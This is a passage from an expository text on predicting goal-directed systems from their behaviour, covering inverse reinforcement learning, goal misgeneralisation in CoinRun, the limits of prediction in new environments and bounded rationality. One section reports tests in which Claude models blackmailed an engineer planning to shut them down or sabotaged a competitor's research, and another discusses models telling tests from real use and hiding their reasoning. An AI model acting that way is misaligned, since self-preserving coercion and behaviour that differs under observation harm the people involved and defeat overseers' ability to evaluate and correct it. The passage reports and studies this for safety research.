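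If Simon is right, a forecaster with a good map of the beach can predict most of the ant's path from a very simple goal. But nearly all of the prediction's accuracy may come from the map. Suppose the ant is in a narrow gully that is closed at one end and opens at the nest. An ant that wants to go home and an ant that wanders about and dislikes climbing will both come out at the nest. On flat, open sand, only the first ant will walk roughly straight home. A forecaster who wants to know whether the ant has a goal should therefore watch it on flat sand, even though its path through the gully is easier to predict.

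The ant's internal mechanisms can matter more than the parable implies. Desert ants keep a running estimate of the direction and distance to their nest. If an experimenter picks one up at a feeding place and moves it, it walks the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the feeding place. A forecaster who knew only the layout of the desert and the ant's goal of getting home would predict the wrong path, because they would also need to know how the ant keeps track of its position.

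Simon's extension to people relies on a broad definition of their environment. He was inclined to count a person's long-term memory as part of the environment to which their thinking adapts. On that definition, nearly everything that distinguishes a chess master from a beginner belongs to the environment, so it is less surprising that what remains of the person looks simple. Someone predicting the master's next move needs the contents of that memory, whether or not it counts as part of the environment.

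### Comparing with a constrained random chooser

One can separate the two effects of a restriction by comparing the system with a random chooser that has the same action set and budget. If the observer sees only survivors, the random chooser should also face the same risk of elimination.

Suppose a delivery robot passes 100 junctions in a warehouse. Only one aisle is open at 90 of them, and four are open at each of the other ten. A modeller predicts that the robot will always take the shortest route to the loading bay, and is right 97 times. That is reliable enough for anyone who only needs to stay out of the robot's way, but a robot that chose at random among the open aisles would match the prediction 92.5 times on average. All the evidence about the robot's goal comes from the ten junctions with four open aisles, where the model was right seven times and would be right 2.5 times on average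 if the robot chose at random. A random robot would have about a 0.35% chance of matching at least seven of the ten predictions, so the evidence is fairly strong, but the 97% accuracy doesn't show this.

Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, apply the same idea to individual shoppers. Earlier researchers assumed that a shopper maximises utility unless the data show otherwise. Cherchye and colleagues instead assume that the shopper chooses at random, and reject this only if the choices are more consistent than random ones would usually be. They keep each occasion's budget, shuffle across occasions the proportions in which the shopper bought the goods, and recalculate the cost efficiency index for each reordering.

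In one artificial example with nine purchases of two goods, the shopper's index is 0.984, above the cut-off of 0.95 that economists often use. But 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orderings score at least as high, so one can reject random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

Whether a test gains or loses power as the number of goods increases depends on the kind of random chooser. Cherchye and colleagues found that their test gained power, whereas Crawford and Tian found that consistency tests lose it. The difference probably arises because Crawford and Tian's random chooser draws the share of *spending* on each good. A shopper who spends a given share on rice automatically buys more rice when it is cheap, much as a Cobb-Douglas maximiser would. Cherchye and colleagues' chooser draws the proportions of the *quantities*, so it may buy mostly rice even when rice is expensive.

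Comparison with Cherchye and colleagues' random chooser can also make a utility maximiser look random. This happens with someone who always wants exactly two units of cereal with one of milk, and has no use for extra amounts of either, because the proportions never respond to prices. Cherchye and colleagues exclude such tastes by assumption. A modeller who suspects them should pick a different random chooser, and one who doesn't know what to suspect can try several.

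If the random chooser predicts as well as the maximiser, the forecast is still usable, but its accuracy depends on the constraint. For example, a tram company predicting where its trams will be tomorrow should check the track before asking the drivers about their plans.

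## Predicting behaviour in an environment where the system has not been observed

Suppose a warehouse robot carries every parcel by the shortest route to the loading bay, and its charger stands beside the bay door. For a month, a modeller predicts every turn correctly by assuming that the robot's goal is to reach the bay. Assuming that its goal is to reach the charger would have given the same predictions. If the manager then moves the charger to the far end of the building, the two assumptions predict different routes, and the month of correct predictions gives no reason to favour either.

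Knowing the robot's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour, which can also depend on what it believes about cause and effect. Suppose the robot does want to deliver parcels, and a green light always comes on shortly before the bay door opens. The robot may believe that the light opens the door, or that an arriving lorry triggers both. It would behave the same way under either belief until an electrician, in full view of the robot, switches the light on by hand. The robot will then drive up to the door if it believes the light opens it, and stay where it is if it believes the lorry does.

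More data from the same warehouse would not help in either case. The observer has to see the system somewhere else, or have some other reason to reject one of the explanations.

### Inferring a goal from several environments

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of working out a system's goal from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function that assigns a number to each state of the environment, and an algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the algorithm starts from the policy and searches for the reward function. In the basic version, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the observer knows how the environment works and assumes that the system behaves optimally in it.

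The observer can test any candidate reward function by checking whether each observed action does at least as well under it as the alternatives. Each check is a linear inequality, as in Afriat's test for shoppers, and infinitely many reward functions may pass every check.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the ambiguity about a system's reward function that an observer can remove from the ambiguity that always remains. Observing the system in more environments can never determine the function's zero point and unit, which do not affect predictions, or rule out a constant function. The rest of the ambiguity depends on the environments in which the observer has watched the system, and watching it in a well-chosen new one can reduce it.

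In their example, a system in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x and then stays there. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is rewarding too, though less so, and lies on a shortest path to x, so visiting it causes no delay. Rearranging the walls can show that y is rewarding. In another maze, the system goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If a reward loses a fifth of its value with each step of delay, the seven extra steps reduce the value of x to 0.8⁷, or about 21%, so y must be worth at least about 21% as much as x. The observer can use that figure to predict routes through mazes that the system has never entered.

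An experimenter who could give actions any consequences would need only about 20 environments to measure the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. The experimenter first finds the best state by a knockout tournament, in which the states are paired up and the system chooses where to stay within each pair. A similar tournament finds the worst state. At every other state, the experimenter then offers the system a choice between staying there and a lottery between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the system is nearly indifferent, as we did earlier to measure the utility of a holiday in Bangkok. Few environments are needed because each one can test many states at once.

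Nobody has that much control over a real animal or robot, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only build walls. Their simulated grid has 10 by 10 squares, of which one gives a reward of 10, five give 1 and the rest give nothing. The best single-maze method they found still misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5 on average. Their alternative picks each new maze so that even the least informative response would eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. They prove that this rule eliminates almost as much as the best possible strategy while needing only slightly more mazes.

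Even after the system has been tested in every available maze, several reward functions may still fit its behaviour. This doesn't matter for prediction if they all predict the same behaviour in the environment where the system will be used. Watching the warehouse robot for an afternoon with the charger moved is more useful for prediction than watching it for another month with the charger beside the door. Amin and Singh also assume that the system behaves optimally, so their observer could mistake poor reasoning for an odd goal.

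### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers have produced this kind of ambiguity in trained systems. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the best-known case, in a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing worth points (10). In training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and the system learned to get there competently. When they moved the coin to random places that the player could reach, the system tended to miss it and run to the end of the level.

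Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system's skills carry over to a new environment but its goal does not. Until the coin moved, "collect the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" led to the same predictions. The researchers knew the reward function, but after the coin moved, it predicted the system's behaviour less well than "reach the right-hand end" did. So even someone who knows exactly what a system was trained to do can't safely treat that as its utility function.

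Varying the training levels helps. The researchers trained a series of systems with the coin placed at random in a growing share of levels, and the failure became rarer as that share rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a system trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in it. That is encouraging, since no developer can train a system in every situation it will meet. But only an experiment showed that 20% was enough in this game, and I see no way to calculate the figure for a different one.

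A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), tried to correct the goal after ordinary training. Its system, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), continued to learn on levels where the coin had moved, without receiving any information about reward there. The study reports that ACE generalised to the intended goal. An ordinarily trained system kept a 3.63% advantage on the new levels. The study says that learning to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck is a more plausible explanation for this than an interest in coins. A player that survives longer will run into more coins whatever its goal, so a test score can mislead about what the system is pursuing.

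### Same record, different beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked how far an observer who knows a system's utility function exactly can predict its decisions in a new environment. They assume that the system acts as if it had a world model, meaning a set of causal rules for how each variable depends on the others, and that it chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to that model. They make no claim about what happens inside the system.

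A system is *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the correct probabilities for what follows each decision there. It is fairly reasonable to assume this of a system that has learned by trial and error in that environment. Grounding also makes the system predictable there, because the observer can estimate the same probabilities from the record of past decisions and outcomes and work out which decision is best.

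In a new environment, the observer has to allow for every world model that fits the record. A system is *weakly predictable* there if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it is worse than some alternative under all these models. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. The two are equivalent when there are only two options. With three treatments, the observer might be able to rule out one without knowing which of the other two the system will prescribe.

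Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Utility is 1 if the treatment succeeds and 0 if it fails. A blood-pressure measurement, coded as 0 or 1, also affects the outcome. Patients are of five equally common types, which neither the system nor the observer can tell apart. In the table, 1 means success. The last four columns show what two possible world models, M and N, imply if a second drug fixes every patient's reading at 1.

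| Patient type | Usual reading | A, usually | B, usually | A, fixed (M) | B, fixed (M) | A, fixed (N) | B, fixed (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Without the second drug, B succeeds more often, and a system with either world model will choose it. With the second drug, a system with model M still chooses B, because it expects a success rate of 0.8 from B and 0.2 from A. A system with model N switches to A, because it expects 0.8 from A and 0.4 from B. Treating a million more patients without the second drug wouldn't help the observer predict this choice, because without it both models give the same probability to every combination of treatment, reading and outcome.

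The models can disagree because of types 2, 3 and 5. The record never shows these patients with a reading of 1, so a world model can imply anything about how they would respond to that reading. Types 1 and 4 already have a reading of 1, so the drug changes nothing for them, and M and N must agree about them.

This also tells us how far the record narrows the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues define the *preference gap* between two decisions as the difference between their expected utilities in the new environment, according to the system's world model. Treatment B succeeds for types 1 and 4, so its success rate is at least 0.4 under any grounded model. Treatment A succeeds for type 4 and fails for type 1. At best it also succeeds for the three unknown types, which gives 0.8. The gap in favour of B is therefore at least

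0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

At worst for A, it succeeds only for type 4 while B succeeds for everyone, so the gap in favour of A is at least

0.2 − 1 = −0.8.

The observer can rule out a treatment only if the lowest possible gap in favour of the other is above zero. Both lowest gaps are negative, so the observer can't rule out either A or B. The record still helps, because without it each gap could have been as low as −1.

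### When the record excludes an option

Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this test for changes that fix a variable at a known value. The observer can rule out a decision if and only if that decision's best case in the new environment is worse than some other decision's worst case. The best case assumes that the decision succeeds wherever the record has no data, and the worst case assumes that it fails there. If the test doesn't rule out a decision, then for any given alternative, some grounded world model makes the decision the better choice, so further analysis of the same record can't rule it out.

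What matters most is how common the new condition was in the old environment. Among patients with a reading of 1, B always succeeds and A succeeds half the time. Keep those rates, but let a share p of patients have a reading of 1. With the drug, B's success rate is at least p, and A's is at most

p/2 + (1 − p).

The worst case for B beats the best case for A when p is above 2/3. In the original example p is only 0.4. If it were 0.75, B would succeed at least 75% of the time and A at most 62.5%, and the observer could rule out A with no knowledge of how the system thinks the disease works. (The observer would still need to have listed every option, since a system that can also refer patients elsewhere might do that.)

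The calculation requires a record of both treatments. An experienced system that always prescribes B would not provide one, so Bellot and colleagues assume that the system spent some time trying both treatments before settling on one. A very competent system with fixed habits may therefore be harder to predict in a new environment than one that still experiments.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI systems before release. Suppose a system can tell whether it is in a test or in real use. Before release, the observer's record contains only tests, so p is zero for real use, and the preference gap between any two decisions could be anything from −1 to 1. Someone who relies on the tests is therefore assuming either that the system can't tell the difference or that the difference has little effect, in the system's world model, on what its actions achieve. This assumption may often be sensible,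 but it needs a basis other than the test results.

Observing the system in several environments can tighten the bounds, provided that it is grounded in each of them. Suppose the new hospital fixes both the blood-pressure reading and the patients' diet. If only 20% of patients in the ordinary record have that reading and that diet, then with the same success rates as before, the lowest possible gap in favour of B is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. Now suppose the observer also has records from a trial in which everyone followed the diet, and 75% of those patients had the right reading. The lowest possible gap rises to 0.75 − 0.625 = 0.125, so the observer can rule out A. The trial is closer to the new hospital than the ordinary record is, though neither matches it exactly. Under the theorem, the observer can also take the worst case for one treatment from one environment and the best case for the other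 treatment from another.

If the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any decision. Bellot and colleagues prove that the gap between any two decisions can then be as low as −1, whatever the record contains. For instance, the system might believe that a reading of 1 now occurs only in patients of types 2, 3 and 5. It has never seen how these patients respond to treatment when their reading is 1, so it could expect A to cure all of them and B to cure none, or the reverse.

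A little information about the new environment can restore some of the bounds. In one variation, the system has learned mainly from young patients and moves to a hospital for older ones, where it knows that 90% of patients, rather than 40%, have a reading of 1. For patients with that reading, the gap in favour of B is at least −0.55, while the gap in favour of A can still be −1. This calculation is conservative, so the system may be more predictable than these bounds suggest.

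### Looser assumptions and wider bounds

Real systems will not satisfy these assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues relax them one at a time. The table shows the results for the example where the drug fixes every reading at 1.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding and known utility | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Approximate grounding | −0.55 | −0.88 |
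| Exact grounding, utility known only through a proxy | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Nothing about how the system's utility relates to success | −1 | −1 |

Approximate grounding means the system's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in *total variation distance*, the largest error in the probability of any event. Bellot and colleagues estimated the figures by sampling many slightly wrong sets of probabilities and taking the lowest gap they found. Such sampling can miss the extremes. If we move 0.1 of probability in the worst direction for each treatment, the gaps are −0.6 and −0.9.

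In the third row, the system maximises its own notion of health, which the observer can't measure. The observer knows only that the system's measure also counts at least 90% of official successes as successes. If that figure is raised to 100%, the lowest gaps are still −0.6 and −0.8, and the system might still count some official failures as successes. The observer doesn't have to know how the two measures are related in the new environment, because the bounds allow for any relationship there. This matters because the relationship can change between environments. In CoinRun, reaching the end and getting the coin always coincided in training, but not always in the tests.

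A system may also fail to notice small differences in utility. Bellot and colleagues model this with a threshold, λ, by which one decision must beat another before the observer can rule out the worse one. In the trial with the fixed diet, B beat A by at least 0.125. An observer who thinks the system reliably notices differences of 0.1 can rule out A, but one who sets the threshold at 0.2 can't.

Extra knowledge narrows the bounds again. If the observer has reason to think that a recorded variable, such as age, accounts for the association between blood pressure and recovery, the record contains more information about what happens when a drug changes the reading. In one worked example, Bellot and colleagues find strictly tighter bounds than −0.4 and −0.8. But the observer must also assume that the system knows about this structure.

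These bounds are worst cases that allow for every grounded world model, however strange. Most forecasters would consider some of these models less likely than others. A doctor who knows how the second drug works might consider model N absurd and confidently predict B. This is a reasonable and probably unavoidable way to forecast. The bounds are still useful because they distinguish the part of a forecast based on the record from the part based on the forecaster's view of what a sensible system would believe.

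### What competence implies about beliefs

So far the observer has watched a system do one job, but an observer can learn much more about the beliefs of a system that does many jobs well. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals must have an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can extract this model from the agent's policy.

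Suppose a push opens a stiff door with some probability that the observer doesn't know. The observer gives a robot a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open at least k times in 100 pushes, or press a red button and then have the door open fewer than k times. A competent robot presses green when k is small and red when k is large. If it switches when k is about 70, the observer can infer that a push opens the door about 70% of the time, without seeing anyone push it.

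The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, in which the agent can see the whole state, can get from any state to any other, and has at least two actions, and in which the rules don't change over time. The agent has to handle goals made up of as many as n steps. On each one, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If an action really leads to some state with probability P, the error in the extracted probability is then at most

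√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of 1/2 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.1 if the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.01 if it can handle goals of 5,001 steps. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With 51 steps, the error for an event with a probability of 0.001 could be more than six times that probability. So an agent can be very competent by this standard and still be badly wrong about rare accidents.

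The theorem gives no guarantee for agents that pursue only the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of even a perfect agent of this kind gives no information about the probabilities. A robot choosing the push most likely to open the door now must identify the best push, but it doesn't need to estimate how often that push works.

They also tested the method on agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so strictly speaking the guarantee put no limit on the error in the extracted models. The models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This suggests the method can work on agents that fail at some goals, at least in an environment this simple.

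Knowing that an agent is widely competent helps an observer predict its behaviour mainly by ruling out many of the world models that a single record allows. The observer recovers how the environment actually behaves, because the agent couldn't have succeeded so widely without encoding it. If the agent instead acts consistently on its own beliefs, true or not, the same procedure recovers those beliefs. The observer can then work out what the agent would do in situations governed by the same rules.

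A new environment may have different rules, though. Richens and colleagues point out that pursuing new goals in the same environment requires less causal knowledge than adapting to a new environment. In the medical example, models M and N give the same probabilities without the second drug, so a system with either model can do equally well at any goal a doctor might set in the ordinary clinic. Their probabilities differ only when something fixes the reading. If M is true, a system that relied on N would then choose A and succeed 20% of the time, when it could have succeeded 80% of the time. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model.

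Several theorems now give conditions under which agents learn world models, as Bellot and colleagues note. I don't think these theorems remove the original difficulty, because the observer still has to infer from the system's success in some environments that it will do well in others. That inference is itself a prediction about environments where nobody has observed the system.

The theorems also need someone to supply the goals. Richens and colleagues use a known goal to infer the world model, the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a known world model to infer the goal. Someone who knows neither can often explain a surprising action by changing either one. The CoinRun system's skill at reaching the end of a level suggests that it had learned a good deal about lava and monsters, but the researchers couldn't tell from that skill whether getting the coin was one of its goals.

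### Whether trained behaviour carries over in current language models

Developers of language models face this problem in practice when they train a model to behave well in some situations and hope it will behave well in others. Most of the recent evidence comes from Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied tests that place a model in fictional ethical dilemmas where it can use software tools to, for example, blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down or sabotage a competitor's research. The Claude 4 models sometimes did such things. Nearly all of their training in good behaviour had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this was largely why they misbehaved.

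Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Changing the process that generated the examples so that the assistant more often reasoned about its ethics and values lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%.

In a quite different set of examples, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant takes no action of its own. Kutasov and colleagues needed only about a 28th as much of this material to achieve the same improvement on the dilemma tests. But the model trained on advice did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour. Someone who had seen only the dilemma tests would have had no reason to expect the two models to differ.

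A similar problem occurred with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released to the public. Training on artificial dilemmas brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can stop a problem from showing up in a test without fixing much of it. A good test score is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour in other situations if the developer trained the model on cases like those in the test.

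It is also hard to tell in advance which changes in the environment matter. When researchers changed the AI's name in one test scenario from Claude to something else, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often. Few observers would have thought to record the name as a variable. The researchers suspect that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AI characters behave in the text it first learned from.

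Some training affects behaviour even in settings unlike the training data. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the training material didn't look much like the tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten measurable faults, including deception and flattery. The improvements from the best methods extended to a benchmark that the agents had not trained on, to longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These checks measured the same fault in a new setting, and generalising that way is probably easier than generalising from giving advice to resisting temptation.

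Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they were meant to behave, then on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values. As with the coin at the end of the level, the examples fitted more than one lesson, but here the researchers had some control over which one the model learned.

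The overall record seems mixed to poor. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training intended to make models behave well often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team's summary of its experience, so on any particular point it is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the team has seen many more attempts than outsiders have.

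A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals what the model expects its actions to achieve, but Lindsey reports that this evidence is becoming less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. That is one reason the team is putting more effort into examining models' internal activity directly, which could help to distinguish two systems before they enter the environment where their behaviour differs.

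## Limited memory, limited computation and systematic error

An observer may know exactly what a system wants and believes and still mispredict it, because the system can't remember or work out enough to find its best action. The modeller can treat these limits as a restriction on the policies the system can follow. A robot without memory, for example, can't follow any policy that depends on what happened a minute ago. The modeller then predicts that the system will follow the best of the remaining policies.

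Modelling a system as optimal within its limits is reasonable if design, training or long practice has pushed it towards the best policy it is capable of. The modeller also needs independent evidence of the limits, because every policy is the best in a class that contains only that policy. A modeller who picks the limits after seeing the behaviour can therefore make any behaviour optimal, just as one who is free to imagine the environment can make any deterministic policy the only optimal one.

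### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. He needs to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he will have to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

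A model without limits predicts that he will take the second exit and get 4, but he has no way to follow that policy. If he plans always to exit, he exits too early and gets 0. If he plans always to drive on, he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random at each intersection. If he drives on with probability p each time, he ends up at the motel with probability p² and at home with probability p(1 − p), so his expected payoff is

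p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives the driver an expected payoff of 1.25. Continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit is best and gives 4/3. Since the best policy within his limits is random, the model can predict only probabilities: 1/3 for the disastrous area, 2/9 for home and 4/9 for the motel.

Without limits, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as a random one. Here that policy is "drive on once, then exit", which the driver can't follow. He needs to toss a coin at each intersection, because a single toss in the bar would only choose between payoffs of 0 and 1.

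Piccione and Rubinstein show that choosing at random can be strictly better than every fixed rule only when forgetting lets a system pass through the same-looking situation twice on one journey. If the driver had merely forgotten the traffic report, some fixed rule would do at least as well as any random one. Persistent randomness in a system that never repeats a situation in this way therefore needs an explanation other than poor memory.

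Even a perfect model of the driver predicts his next move only slightly better than a uniform guess. An observer who knows that he drives on with probability 2/3 gets an average log score of −0.64 nats per intersection, compared with −0.69 for a uniform guess.

The forecast also depends on when the driver optimises. Suppose he reconsiders his plan at an intersection. Under that plan he is certain to reach the first intersection and has a 2/3 chance of reaching the second, so it seems natural for him to believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first. If he recalculates the best probability of driving on, for this intersection and any later one, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, even though he has learned nothing he didn't expect when he made the plan. If he used 1/3 throughout, his expected payoff would fall to 1.

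Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ, but that there is no inconsistency if the driver at an intersection chooses only for that intersection and assumes he will drive on with probability 2/3 at the other. Exiting is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and driving on is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. A forecaster can use 2/3 if a designer or natural selection fixed the policy in advance. If the system recalculates as it goes, the forecaster also needs to know how it does so.

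### Updating beliefs with limited memory

It is often convenient to start predicting a system in the middle of its task. To do this, the observer updates the beliefs attributed to the system using what the system has just seen and done, then works out the system's best way to continue. McGregor and colleagues proved that for systems without limits, some attribution of beliefs and goals always allows this. For systems with limits, there may be no such attribution, but they also give a condition that guarantees one.

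The observer can update step by step if the system's limits allow policies to be spliced. This means that for any two allowed policies, and any history that could occur under both, the limits also allow the policy that follows the first but switches to the second if that history occurs. Splicing is enough because if the system's policy were not the best available way to continue after some history, splicing in a better continuation would improve the policy as a whole, so the original could not have been the best one.

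A system that can't randomise satisfies the condition, because splicing two deterministic policies produces another deterministic policy. So does a clumsy system that presses every button with at least 1% probability at each step. The absent-minded driver doesn't satisfy it, because splicing "usually drive on" with "usually exit" after one intersection produces a policy that differs between the two intersections, and he lacks the memory to follow it.

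McGregor and colleagues use a version of the problem with endless exits, where only taking the second counts as success. The best memoryless driver takes each exit with probability one half and succeeds a quarter of the time. Once he has passed the first exit, it would be best to take the next with near certainty. An observer who updated the driver's beliefs would predict this, but the driver still takes it only half the time.

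The same failure can occur in a system that has some memory and never chooses at random. For example, a robot might have three memory states, with its action depending only on its current state. It has to press "start" once and then keep copying whichever of three lights came on last. The task takes four different actions and the robot's three states allow only three, so the best such robot never copies one of the lights. Once "start" has been pressed, a robot that copied all three lights, and pressed "start" only by rare accident, would do much better. Someone who watched only the later stage would see a mistake they couldn't explain from that stage alone. To predict the mistake, they would have to evaluate the robot's policy over the whole task.

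The splicing condition is sufficient but not necessary. A system that can make only one random choice in its lifetime does not meet this condition, because splicing can combine policies that make their random choice at different times. McGregor and colleagues assert, without a formal proof, that step-by-step updating still works for such systems because some deterministic continuation is always at least as good.

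Limits on computation are harder to represent in this framework. McGregor and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish between believing that a jar holds seven biscuits and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A child who knows there are seven biscuits might still need a minute to work out the square. To predict such delays and errors, a model has to include something about how the system processes information.

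### Noise, prices and programs

The simplest model of limited computation is the noisy-choice rule used to calculate maximum entropy goal-directedness, which has a rationality parameter β. A strict maximiser never takes the worse of two options, however small the difference. With β = 1, a noisy chooser takes the better option 73% of the time if it is better by one unit of utility, and 95% if it is better by three. So the rule predicts that mistakes will happen, and that mistakes that lose more utility will be rarer.

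The rule also implies that the relative probability of two options doesn't depend on what else is available, which is often wrong. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The rule gives each of the three options a probability of 1/3, so it predicts that the commuter will drive less often, although neither driving nor taking the bus has become better or worse.

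Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a more general rule by putting a price on information. Their chooser starts with a habit, p₀, which gives the probability of each action before any thought about its utility. Thinking changes these probabilities to p, at a cost that grows with the size of the change. The chooser maximises

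Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) × log(p(a)/p₀(a)).

The left-hand sum is expected utility. The right-hand sum measures in nats how far the choice has moved from habit, and 1/β is the price per nat. The solution is

p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Σ p₀(a′) × exp(β × U(a′)), summed over all available actions a′.

When β is zero, the chooser simply follows habit. The noisy-choice rule is the special case in which habit favours no action.

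Suppose a commuter takes the left-hand road on 90% of mornings out of habit, and today the right-hand road is better by two units of utility. A strict maximiser turns right. With β = 1, the noisy-choice rule gives turning right a probability of 88%, while the rule with a habit, which comes from the penalty on information, gives it 45%. The rule with a habit therefore predicts that mistakes will lean towards the usual choice. It can also handle the addition of a blue bus if the modeller divides the old habit of taking the bus between the two buses, but the modeller has to know beforehand that the commuter treats them as one option.

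Ortega and Braun interpret β as an amount of search. For example, suppose a person draws numbered balls from an urn, putting each one back, and keeps the highest number seen. If the numbers run from 1 to 10 and are equally common, the chance of finding a 10 is 10% with one draw, 65% with ten, and 99.5% with fifty. Later draws add less and less, so if each draw uses resources, it is eventually better to stop.

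This interpretation avoids a regress. Finding the best choice after accounting for the effort of thinking is harder than just finding the best choice, so a system can't save effort by solving that problem. A system that searches at random until its time runs out doesn't have to solve it, and only the observer needs the formula. However, β is fairly loosely related to the number of draws. Ortega and Braun's theorem guarantees close agreement between the search and the formula only for long searches, when both pick the best option almost every time.

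They find a closer connection in a standard psychological model of choices between two options, where noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. That model gives the same choice probabilities as their rule, with β proportional to the time the decision takes. An observer could test this by giving people less time and checking whether their choices move towards habit by the predicted amount. Their account of the Allais choices is less convincing because it may need β to change with the context, and the model predicts very little if the modeller can pick a new β for every question.

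Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* models the machine more directly. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program with the highest expected utility in a given set of environments, among all the programs its machine can run. In tournament chess, a program that searches every line to the end would eventually find the right move, but it would lose on time long before then. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results. Nobody knows which, so the definition can be used to predict behaviour only if the set of programs is small enough to search, or if the designers have probably come close to the best one.

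A mail-sorting machine has to choose a bin for each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three rules, with running times and qualities from a worked example by Russell and Subramanian. Quality is the expected reward from acting on a rule's answer, and the reward is zero if no rule has finished by the deadline. The table shows the expected reward from running each rule alone.

| Deadline | Quick rule (2 s, quality 0.2) | Medium rule (5 s, quality 0.5) | Slow rule (7 s, quality 0.7) |
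|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 seconds | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Unknown, equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

A model that ignores limits on computation predicts that the machine will choose the best bin for every letter, whatever the deadline. The bounded-optimal model predicts that the machine will use a worse rule when time is short, and that it may avoid its best rule when the deadline is uncertain. With the unknown deadline, running the quick rule and then the medium one also gives 0.25, so the model doesn't predict which of the two tied programs the machine will use. The bounded-optimal model can also predict the effect of new hardware. A processor twice as fast would finish the slow rule in 3.5 seconds, so with a 4-second deadline the best program would use the slow rule instead of the quick one. Someone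 using the noisy-choice rule would have to observe the new machine and fit β again.

### Separating wants from mistakes

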